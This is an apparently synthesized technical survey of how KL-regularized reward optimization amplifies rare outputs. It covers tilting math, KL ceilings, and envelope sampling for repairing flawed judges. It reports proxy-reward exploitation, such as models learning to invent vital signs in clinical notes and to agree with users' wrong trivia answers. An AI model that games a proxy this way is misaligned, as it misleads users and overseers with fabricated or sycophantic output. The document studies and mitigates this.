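# Tail behavior of reward-tilted language models and the amplification of rare outputs

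## How a reward reweights a language model's outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce in answer to a prompt. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually train it again so that its outputs score well on some measure of quality, called the reward. In the ideal result of this second stage, each output's probability is its original probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this operation exponential tilting. It can increase the probability of a rare output by a much larger factor than that of a common one. A probability of 30% can at most a little more than triple, but an output that the original model would produce once in a million attempts can become the usual answer if its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by enough.

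Developers mostly check a reward on outputs that the original model commonly produces, so a mistake that affects only rare outputs is hard to detect before training. After training, those outputs may dominate what the model produces. The same reweighting can help when the rare outputs are correct solutions to a hard problem.

### Outputs, rewards and KL divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution over complete texts. We write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability of output $y$ under the base model, the model before reward optimization. Almost any particular text has an extremely small probability, so we usually study the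 total probability of a group of outputs, such as all answers that contain a false citation.

A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each output. The true reward measures what developers want, but it is often too expensive to obtain at scale. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) gives the example of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note. Developers therefore optimize a proxy reward, a learned or cheap score such as the grade another language model gives the note. The reward error of an output is its proxy reward minus its true reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model that learns to predict people's choices between pairs of outputs. The developer trains the language model to raise the predicted score.

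To measure how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from the base model, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, or how many times as likely an output is under the new model as under the base model. KL divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm over the new model's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that always returned one particular output with a base probability of one in a million would have a KL divergence of $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 13.8 nats, from the base model. Dropping outputs adds much less divergence than promoting rare ones. A model that dropped outputs making up half of the base model's probability, and kept the rest in proportion, would have a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

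### Deriving the tilted model

Suppose a developer maximized the expected reward and nothing else. The best possible model would put all of its probability on the single highest-scoring output, however unlikely that output was to begin with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that a perfect reward would not prevent it. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that the developer maximizes

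$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ is the tilt strength. A large $\beta$ means a weak penalty and a hard pursuit of reward. (Many papers, including that of Korbak and colleagues, use the letter β for the penalty's coefficient, which is the inverse of the tilt strength.)

Finding the maximizer takes a few lines of algebra, which Dandapanthula and colleagues set out in full. Both terms of $J$ are averages over $\pi$, so they combine into one sum:

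$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\pi(y)}$$

The numerator looks like a probability distribution but does not add up to one. Its total is $Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, the base-model average of $e^{\beta r}$, which goes by the name of exponential moment. Dividing by $Z$ gives a proper distribution, the tilted model:

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

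Substituting $Z\,\pi_\beta(y)$ for the numerator splits the objective in two:

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. So the tilted model $\pi_\beta$ is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is $\ln Z/\beta$.

A toy case with three possible outputs shows the formula at work. Output C is rare and has the highest reward.

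| Output | Reward | Base probability | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 75.7% | 44.2% | 0.5% |
| B | 1 | 9.9% | 22.6% | 35.9% | 3.2% |
| C | 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 19.8% | 96.3% |

At β = 1 an observer would probably notice that B has grown and overlook C, but at β = 4 almost only C remains.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the tilted model, because the constant cancels against $Z$. The model depends only on differences in reward multiplied by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ it is the base model, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it approaches plain reward maximization. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) also note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that the tilted models give the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. If another model had a higher expected reward than $\pi_\beta$ at the same or lower divergence, it would have a higher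 $J$, which is impossible because $\pi_\beta$ maximizes $J$. A developer who sets a KL budget (a maximum allowed divergence) is therefore aiming for the same family of models as one who sets a KL penalty.

The formula is older than language models. Wang and colleagues trace it to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and by Csiszár in 1975. In 2022, Korbak and colleagues gave it an influential Bayesian interpretation for language models, when they said the motivation for the KL penalty was not widely understood. They treat the base model as a prior, the factor $e^{\beta r(y)}$ as evidence about which outputs are desirable, and the tilted model as the posterior that combines the two. On this reading, the KL penalty turns reward maximization into an update of prior beliefs, so it is more than an ad hoc stabilizer. Researchers still rely on this equivalence, which *Agentic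 Monte Carlo* (2026) restates with a proof.

### The ideal solution and actual training

The Bayesian reading distinguishes a bad target distribution, which results from a wrong reward, from training that fails to reach the target. Nobody can compute the tilted model of a real system directly from the formula, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. Training algorithms instead approach it by drawing samples from the current model, scoring them and adjusting the model's parameters a little at a time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, as designed to approximate the formula when training nearly converges and the model is flexible enough to represent the target distribution.

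A finite training run may not get that close. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem with a single prompt in which the base model gives the best responses a probability of at least one in six. They then apply REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO, under favorable conditions: exact gradients with no sampling noise, a separate parameter for each response, and a KL penalty of any strength or none. The expected reward rises at every step, but the probability of the best responses falls to an exponentially small value, and the algorithm then takes exponentially many steps to recover. Without the penalty, the gradient for a response's parameter equals the response's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A common response with a good reward can therefore gain probability faster than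 a less common one with a better reward, and once the better response has become very rare, its gradient is tiny too.

This is a constructed worst case, but Huang and colleagues expect the effect to persist in practice. There are also few general guarantees that training reaches the optimum. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves that its version of PPO approaches a point where the gradient is small, but it does not claim that this point is the global optimum or cover language model fine-tuning in general. Training may also never sample very rare outputs. A run that draws a hundred thousand samples in total will most likely never produce a one-in-a-million output, and can then reinforce it only indirectly, through parameters it shares with similar outputs.

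Training can also tilt the model more than the nominal setting implies. Huang and colleagues show that a developer can avoid the collapse by periodically resetting the reference point of the KL penalty to the current model. But tilt strengths add up across these stages, because tilting an already tilted model multiplies in another exponential factor. Ten exact stages at β = 2 equal a single tilt of the original model at β = 20. Even a strong penalty at every stage therefore sets no fixed limit on the total distance from the base model.

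### How tilting changes the odds of a group

The formula for single outputs leads to an equally simple one for groups. Let $A$ be any group of outputs, with base probability $p$. Let $M_{\text{in}}$ be the base-model average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the outputs in the group, and $M_{\text{out}}$ the same average over all the others. These are the group's exponential moments inside and outside. Summing the tilted probabilities gives $p\,M_{\text{in}}/Z$ for the group and $(1-p)\,M_{\text{out}}/Z$ for the rest. Dividing one by the other removes $Z$, and with $q$ for the group's new probability,

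$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{M_{\text{in}}}{M_{\text{out}}}$$

Tilting multiplies the odds of any group of outputs by $M_{\text{in}}/M_{\text{out}}$, where $M_{\text{in}}$ and $M_{\text{out}}$ are the exponential moments of the reward inside and outside the group. Shapira and colleagues state the same fact as a difference in probabilities and conclude that a behavior becomes more frequent exactly when $M_{\text{in}}$ is larger than $M_{\text{out}}$.

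In the simplest case, all outputs outside the group have the same reward, and all outputs in the group have a reward higher by $\Delta$. The reward then multiplies the group's odds by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. A group that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches even odds when $e^{\beta\Delta}$ is about a million, or $\beta\Delta\approx 13.8$.

| βΔ | Probability of a group that started at one in a million |
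|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 50% |
| 15 | 77% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

With a KL coefficient of 0.05, for instance, β is 20, and a reward gap of 0.69 is enough for the group to make up half of all outputs. The transition is also abrupt. If Δ is 1, the group makes up about one in 900 outputs at β = 7, which a tester might dismiss as unimportant, and more than half at β = 14.

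Dandapanthula and colleagues computed such a tilt for a real model. They had a Qwen language model answer trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and restricted it to two outputs, the correct answer and the user's. The same model, instructed to reward agreement, provided the proxy reward. The base model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and an exact tilt at β = 4 raised this to 37.7%. The odds of an error rose from about 1:31 to about 3:5, a factor of 19. On a single question, a reward gap of 0.74 would produce that factor, but this is only a rough guide because the reported rates are averages over many questions with different gaps. The calculation involved no training, so it shows what the formula implies for a real model's probabilities but not how close a training run would come to them.

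When rewards vary within a group of outputs, the average reward is a poor guide to how the group's probability will change. Suppose 99% of the outputs in a group have reward −1 and 1% have reward 3, while everything outside has reward 0. The group's average reward is −0.96, below the average outside. At β = 1 the inside moment is 0.57, and the group's odds shrink by almost half. At β = 2 the moment is 4.2, and at β = 3 it is 81, so the odds grow instead, nearly all because of the high-scoring 1%. A developer who saw the behavior decline under weak optimization would be wrong to expect the same under strong optimization. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that averages decide the direction of change only for small β, where the shift in the group's probability is approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward. As β grows, a few extreme outputs can dominate the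 exponential moment and reverse the direction of change.

### The ceiling that a KL budget puts on rare events

A natural response is to limit how far the new model can move from the original. If its KL divergence from the original can be at most $K$ nats, how likely can a rare event become?

For a group $A$ that goes from probability $p$ to probability $q$, the KL divergence splits into the cost of moving probability between the group and the rest, and the cost of rearranging outputs within each side:

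$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}+q\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{in}}+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{out}}$$

The last two terms are KL divergences between the distributions within each side, so they cannot be negative. Dropping them leaves the two-outcome bound:

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;K$$

The largest $q$ that satisfies this inequality is the ceiling for every model within the budget, whatever the reward or training method. A tilt can reach this ceiling if its reward has one value inside the group and another outside. Such a tilt leaves the relative probabilities of outputs within each side unchanged, so it uses the whole budget to raise the group's probability.

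| KL budget | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in a million | Starting at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 nats | 39% | 18% | 11% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

A KL divergence of ten nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 76%. Over a 500-token answer, that averages 0.02 nats per token, a change that would be hard to notice at any single word. Even 0.01 nats for the whole answer can raise the probability to 0.16%, some 1,600 times the starting rate. Developers often track KL divergence as an average over prompts, so a run that averages one nat could have diverged by ten nats on a tenth of its prompts and not at all on the others.

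The ceiling falls so slowly because it depends on the event's rarity only through a logarithm, as a slightly looser version of the bound shows: $q\le (K+\ln 2)/\ln(1/p)$. Making an event a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, raises the denominator only from 13.8 to 20.7. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that under a fixed KL budget, the highest attainable probability for an action with base probability δ shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln(1/\delta)$. Under a constraint on the chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure of distance, it shrinks like $\sqrt{\delta}$.

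A KL penalty keeps some rare outcomes rare, but not all of them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) presents a reasonable argument for the penalty as a safety measure before criticizing it. The argument is that the penalty becomes large when the new model gives substantial probability to something the base model almost rules out, so very bad outcomes that were unlikely should stay very unlikely. This is right for outcomes with a base probability of exactly zero, because any positive probability would make the divergence infinite. It also holds well for an event whose $\ln(1/p)$ is large relative to the budget, such as one particular long text of random characters. But the table shows that it fails for whole categories of behavior with a base probability of one in a million when the budget is several nats.

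Cohen and colleagues then criticize the base model $p$ itself. It predicts what people would write, and in an unfamiliar situation a good predictor has to leave some probability for actions that those people would never take, because it cannot rule them out. The new model can then make those actions more likely with only a moderate KL divergence from the base model. Even a new model that stays close to the base model can therefore be far from the people it imitates. If they would never do something and the base model gives it a probability of 1%, a new model identical to the base model has a KL divergence of zero from the base model and of infinity from the people. The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian predictor, for which more training data barely helps. Their experiment with a real language model produced behavior that they call bad, though not catastrophic, so the argument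 is plausible but not established for present systems.

### Best-of-n, light tails and heavy tails

Reward can also change a system's outputs without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs from the base model, scores each one and returns the output with the highest reward. Only the ranking of the rewards matters, not the gaps between them. Suppose the top-ranked output has a probability p of one in a million. Best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the n draws, which has probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With n = 100 that is about one in ten thousand, and reaching 50% would take about 693,000 draws. Under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n comes close to a tilted model, but Wang and colleagues note that it need not for finite n.

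The effect of tilting, by contrast, depends on how large extreme rewards are and how quickly they become rare. A quantity is light-tailed if its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Human height is an example. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, cites record heights of 272 and 57 centimeters for the tallest and shortest adult men, a ratio of only 4.8. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential, as with city populations. Newman calculates that the largest city in the 2000 United States census had at least 150,000 times as many inhabitants as the smallest town. Raising $t$ from 10 to 20 makes exceeding $t$ about 22,000 times rarer for a light tail in which the chance is $e^{-t}$, but only four times rarer for a heavy tail in which the chance is $1/t^2$.

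If the rewards are heavy-tailed, the exponential moment, which is the average of $e^{\beta r}$, is infinite at every β above zero, because $e^{\beta r}$ grows faster than high rewards become rare. No tilted model then exists. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed reward errors, for which a KL penalty can fail to protect the true reward. In practice, rewards are bounded and outputs have a maximum length, so the moment is always finite, but it may still depend almost entirely on a handful of outputs that nobody has sampled.

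## Rare bad outputs that the reward slightly overrates

Even a small reward error that isn't heavy-tailed can do a lot of damage if the proxy scores a few rare bad outputs slightly above the good ones. How much a developer can guarantee depends on whether the error is small on every output or only on average.

### Small everywhere or small on average

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the proxy and $u=\hat r-r^*$ the reward error. Tilting the base model by the true reward gives an ideal model $\pi^*$, and tilting it by the proxy gives $\hat\pi$. Since $e^{\beta\hat r}=e^{\beta r^*}e^{\beta u}$, the two models differ by a factor of $e^{\beta u}$ per output, apart from rescaling:

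$$\hat\pi(y)=\frac{\pi^*(y)\,e^{\beta u(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^{\beta u}]}$$

So the proxy-tilted model is a tilt of the ideal model, with the reward error $u$ in place of the reward. By the odds formula for groups of outputs, the odds of any event under $\hat\pi$ equal its odds under $\pi^*$ times the ratio of the average of $e^{\beta u}$ inside the event to the average outside it, with both averages taken under $\pi^*$.

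Suppose the error never exceeds $\eta$ in either direction. Then $e^{\beta u}$ lies between $e^{-\beta\eta}$ and $e^{\beta\eta}$ for every output. The two averages lie in the same range, so their ratio is between $e^{-2\beta\eta}$ and $e^{2\beta\eta}$. Therefore, **an error of at most $\eta$ on every output changes the odds of any event by a factor of at most $e^{2\beta\eta}$**. The exponent contains a 2 because the proxy may overrate the event by $\eta$ and underrate everything else by $\eta$. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that this can happen for a single output, so the bound cannot be improved in general. At $\beta = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 7.4, and an event with an ideal probability of one in a million stays below one in 100,000. At $\beta = 10$ and $\eta = 0.7$, the factor is about 1.2 million, which is too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

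Developers can rarely establish even that much, because nobody can check every possible text. They usually estimate an average error from a sample, and a small average bounds nothing in the tail. To prove this, pick any average error $a>0$, however small, and any $\beta>0$. Let the true reward be zero everywhere, and let the proxy overrate a group of base probability $p$ by $a/p$ and make no other errors. The average error is then exactly $a$, but the group's new odds are

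$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\beta a/p}$$

which grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. With a = 0.001 and β = 1, a group that starts at one in 10,000 ends up with 69% of the probability.

That proof relies on very large errors (10 in the numerical example), whereas real scores usually have a fixed range. But capping the size of errors gives only limited protection. If errors can reach 1, an average error of 0.001 still allows an error of 1 on a group of outputs with base probability 0.001, and that group reaches a probability of one half at β = 6.9. Making the average error a thousand times smaller only doubles that β to 13.8.

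Squaring the errors before averaging doesn't solve the problem either. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how far an algorithm's true reward falls short of that of a better model the developer would like to match. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of $\sqrt{C\times\text{mean squared error}}$, where $C$ (at least 16) is the better model's average density ratio. If the better model always returned an output that the base model produces once in a million times, $C$ would be a million, and a mean squared error of one in a million would still allow a shortfall of 0.25. This average density ratio is, up to constants, the chi-squared divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use that divergence as a penalty because it measures how far a reward model's accuracy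 under the base model carries over to a new model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines a measure between the average and the worst case, a tilted average of the squared error that equals the ordinary average at β = 0 and rises with β.

The effect of a proxy's errors depends heavily on which outputs it misgrades. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed the effect of tilting for proxies that order some outputs correctly and others in reverse. When the proxy reversed the order of the best outputs, the results looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed at a larger one. When it ordered only the top 10% correctly and misgraded the rest, the results were close to optimal at a moderate divergence. Accuracy on an arbitrary test set may therefore be a poor guide to how well tilting will work. In experiments reported in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*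 (2026), a reward model's accuracy on examples from the training set predicted the quality of the resulting language model much better than its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 did, and the benchmark accuracy correlated negatively with quality.

### One good output and K bad ones

Dandapanthula and colleagues study a simplified case with one good output, which represents all equally good ones, and $K$ bad outputs that share a small total probability ε equally.

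| | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good output | 1 − ε | 0 | 0 |
| Each of K bad outputs | ε/K | −1 | γ |

The proxy should put the bad outputs below the good one by 1 and instead puts them above it by a margin γ. The reward error is therefore 1 + γ on bad outputs and zero on the good one, which gives an average error of ε(1 + γ) under the base model. Tilting by the proxy multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{\beta\gamma}$, so bad outputs make up half of the total when $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}e^{\beta\gamma}=1$, or

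$$\beta=\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.5, the average error is only 0.0015. The bad outputs reach half of the total probability at β ≈ 13.8, which corresponds to a KL penalty coefficient of about 0.07 and a KL divergence from the base model of 2.8 nats.

| β | Bad outputs after tilting by the proxy | Bad outputs after tilting by the true reward |
|---|---|---|
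| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 1 in 148,000 |
| 10 | 12.9% | 1 in 22 million |
| 13.8 | 50% | 1 in a billion |
| 20 | 95.7% | 1 in 485 billion |

A developer who trusts the proxy reward has a reason to increase β, because stronger optimization would make the model safer if the reward were correct. Ordinary sampling would give the developer little warning, since a test of 1,000 base-model outputs would contain one bad output on average and none 37% of the time.

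A proxy can be informative about common outputs and still fail in this way. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), two outputs each have a base probability of 49%, and the proxy correctly scores the better one higher. But it gives its highest score to a third output, which has a base probability of 2% and is the worst of the three.

### How many labels a repair takes

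Suppose experts score $n$ outputs before training, and the developer replaces the proxy's scores with the true ones for those outputs only. A bad output that no expert has seen keeps its inflated score. With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, each bad output has a base probability of one in 100,000. If the experts miss just one of the hundred, that output still reaches half of the total probability at β ≈ 23, compared with 13.8 for all hundred together. The experts therefore have to find practically all of the bad outputs.

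This is the coupon-collector problem from probability theory. Suppose first that every draw is a bad output and that each is equally likely. If $k$ of them are still missing, the next draw finds a new one with probability $k/K$, so finding it takes $K/k$ draws on average. Adding up these waiting times gives

$$K\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1K\right)\approx K\ln K$$

For K = 100, the exact sum is 519 draws. But a sample from the base model is bad only with probability ε, so collecting all the bad outputs by sampling from the base model takes 1/ε times as many draws, or about 519,000.

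Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that these growth rates are correct up to constant factors. A well-chosen distribution needs about $K\log K$ labels, no distribution can do better, and base-model sampling needs about $(K/\varepsilon)\log K$. For K = 100, ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, their formulas imply that about 1,540 labels from the well-chosen distribution find every bad output. With 71 labels, at least a dozen bad outputs go unscored under any distribution, and base-model sampling misses at least a dozen with 71,000 labels.

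The repair rule is pessimistic because it assumes that labeling one bad output gives no information about the others. If one example were enough to correct them all, the developer would need only about 1,000 base-model samples to find it. Real repairs, such as rewriting a judge's instructions, probably fall between these two cases.

### Envelope sampling

The good distribution in the theorem comes from a method that Dandapanthula and colleagues call envelope sampling. It rests on a bound for the harm that remains after a repair. Let $\tilde r$ be the repaired reward, $\tilde\pi$ the model tilted by it, and $\rho$ the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for labeling. If $J$ is the KL-penalized objective with the true reward, then

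$$J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,C(\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}_\rho(r^*-\tilde r)$$

The variance is the error that remains after the repair, measured on the labeling distribution. The coverage factor $C(\rho)$ is the largest density ratio relative to $\rho$ that any output has under $\tilde\pi$, $\pi^*$ or the tilted models between them.

The proof starts by writing the shortfall on the left as $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)/\beta$. Moving the reward gradually from $\tilde r$ to $r^*$ then expresses this KL divergence as $\beta^2$ times a weighted integral of the variance of the remaining error under the intermediate models, with weights that integrate to one half. Each variance is at most $C(\rho)$ times the variance under $\rho$, which gives the bound.

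A labeling distribution that almost never produces some output has a huge coverage factor if training might make that output common. The developer doesn't know the true reward, so the method considers every reward within a certain distance of the current judge (a language model that grades outputs and serves as the proxy). For each output, it asks how probable the output could become under any of these rewards. If $s$ is the output's probability after optimization against the current judge, the answer is

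$$\bar\pi=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\beta\sigma}},\qquad \sigma=\min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\,S\right\}$$

This is the old probability $s$ with its odds multiplied by $e^{\beta\sigma}$. The developer chooses $M$, which limits the typical correction to the judge, and $S$, which limits the largest correction. Rescaling these upper limits to add up to one gives the envelope distribution. Yuri Shtarkov's 1987 theorem from coding theory implies that no other distribution has a smaller worst-case coverage factor.

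In practice the method has five steps:

1. Train a temporary copy of the base model against the current judge.
2. Draw outputs from this copy and compute the probability $s$ of each.
3. Keep each output with a probability proportional to $\bar\pi/s$, which favors outputs that are rare even under the temporary copy.
4. Have experts label the outputs that remain, and correct the judge.
5. Discard the temporary copy and train the base model against the corrected judge.

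Much of the benefit comes from the temporary copy, which has already moved toward the outputs that the judge overrates. Step 3 matters when the judge overrates several outputs by different amounts. In a simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs rewards of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 2, optimization makes the first about 400 times as likely as the second, so samples from the temporary copy mostly show the first error and rarely include the others. After 64 labels from the copy, more than 3.4 of the original 4.0 units of shortfall remained, compared with less than 0.2 for the envelope.

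Step 3 can also require a very large number of draws. In that simulation, it would have taken about 13 million to keep one output. Training a second temporary model with a bonus for rare outputs avoids this problem in small examples, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have not demonstrated it for full language models. The envelope also treats harmless and harmful rare outputs alike, so it needs more labels as the number of harmless ones grows. Its guarantee assumes that both the true and the corrected reward lie within the chosen distance of the judge, which developers typically cannot verify.

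Zhang and colleagues get around the scarcity of high-scoring samples differently, by taking strong answers from better models and having a language model turn the differences between them into grading criteria. On medical prompts, this raised the trained model's win rate against a fixed competitor from 21.7% to 34.4%. The approach helps a judge tell excellent answers from good ones, but answers from other models may not contain the particular mistakes that would emerge during training.

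### Clinical notes with invented vital signs

Dandapanthula and colleagues tried envelope sampling on a task in which Qwen3-4B writes a clinical note from the transcript of a doctor's appointment. The judge, the larger Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness on nine elements, including documentation of vital signs, so it rewarded notes that made up vital signs. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked completely normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures. The judge gave it 18 out of 18.

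Physicians were too expensive to rate thousands of notes, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra provided the "true" ratings and counted the invented values. For each repair, GPT-5.6 Sol received eight rated notes, from the base model in one condition and from the envelope in the other, and rewrote the judge's scoring instructions. The researchers then trained the base model against each repaired judge with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and tested the models on 16 new appointments.

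| After 128 training updates | Untrained model | Judge repaired with base-model notes | Judge repaired with envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original judge (0 to 1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The failure appeared suddenly. After 32 updates, only 0.5% of notes in either condition had three or more invented vital signs, but after 64 updates the rates were 15.1% and 2.1%. A developer who checked after 32 updates would have seen no reason to prefer one repair over the other.

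The paper prints the new instructions from the repair with base-model notes for only one seed, and they explicitly warn against inventing vital signs. But they generally cap the score for an unsupported claim at one point out of two, while a note earns zero if the appointment provided no vital signs to record. Inventing a value could therefore still raise the score. The instructions from the envelope notes instead give zero points to any invented set of numbers.

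The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in fabrication after 128 updates runs from 4.7 to 40.6 percentage points. In an earlier run with different models and a single seed, fabrication similarly rose from 0.8% to 17.4% with base-model notes and fell to 0.2% with envelope notes. Both runs used a language model in place of physicians, so they measure agreement with that model, not clinical accuracy.

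The experiment also supports looking at optimized outputs in general more strongly than it supports the envelope itself. When the researchers skipped step 3 and labeled notes directly from the temporary copy, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for base-model notes. The two successful methods shared 17 of their 24 selected notes.

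### Trivia answers with a judge that rewards agreement

The second experiment removes the uncertainty about training. It returns to the trivia task in which an exact tilt at β = 4 raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate rises steeply with β, from 6.4% at β = 1 to 89.5% at β = 8.

The task has 58 questions with two possible answers each, making 116 answers to label. Each label replaces the judge's score for that answer with the true one, as in the theoretical model. With these settings, the envelope multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, before rescaling. This pushes the upper limit for nearly every answer close to 100%, and rescaling then gives the right and wrong answers about half each.

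| Source of the labeled answers | Error rate after 256 draws | Draws needed to label all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.5% | more than 14,000 |
| Model optimized against the judge | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

Once all answers have labels, the error rate is 0.06% regardless of how the researchers found them. Sampling from the base model took about 32 times as many draws as sampling from the envelope, close to the predicted ratio of 1/ε for ε = 0.031. This is good evidence for the label-counting argument, although the task fits the argument's assumptions almost perfectly. Real tasks have far more than two possible outputs per prompt, and developers don't usually correct a judge one answer at a time.

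### When training is not an exact tilt

The theory assumes that post-training is an exact tilt. The trivia experiment computes one, but the clinical experiment uses a limited number of DPO updates on a fixed set of notes. Real training can depart systematically from the formula because a model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured how training changes the share of wrong answers among accepted outputs, using a small model that learned 64 multiplication problems. An automatic checker accepted the correct answer to each problem and one particular wrong answer. Both earned the same reward, so an exact tilt would leave the odds between them unchanged. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted outputs. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When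 it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share ended at 16.0%, with too much variation between runs to establish an increase. At the next higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average and increased in all ten runs.

Each time the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on other problems too, and each time the checker rejects it, the model becomes less likely to. When the model had separate parameters for each problem, the number of problems that shared the mistake made almost no difference. The exact tilt can therefore overestimate the danger of an isolated error and underestimate the danger of one that recurs across many prompts. This affects which errors a developer should fix first, since two corrections to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38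 percentage points apart.

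## Best-of-n sampling and tilting at the same KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Researchers usually compare it with training by plotting the average reward each method achieves at a given KL divergence from the base model. The two often achieve similar average rewards, but they can change the probabilities of rare outputs by very different amounts. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, while tilting can multiply it by millions if the reward is high enough.

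### How best-of-n reweights outputs

Suppose that no two outputs have the same reward. Let $u(y)$ be the reward quantile of output $y$, meaning the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than $y$. All $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $u(y)^n$, and all of them score strictly lower with probability $(u(y)-\pi_0(y))^n$. Best-of-n returns $y$ when the first event happens without the second. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, therefore obtain

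$$\pi_n(y)=u(y)^n-\big(u(y)-\pi_0(y)\big)^n$$

Individual long texts have tiny probabilities, and the difference is then very close to

$$\pi_n(y)\approx \pi_0(y)\times n\,u(y)^{n-1}$$

With n = 10, best-of-n sampling makes only outputs above the 77th percentile of reward more likely. The highest-ranked outputs become ten times as likely, an output at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 50 times less likely.

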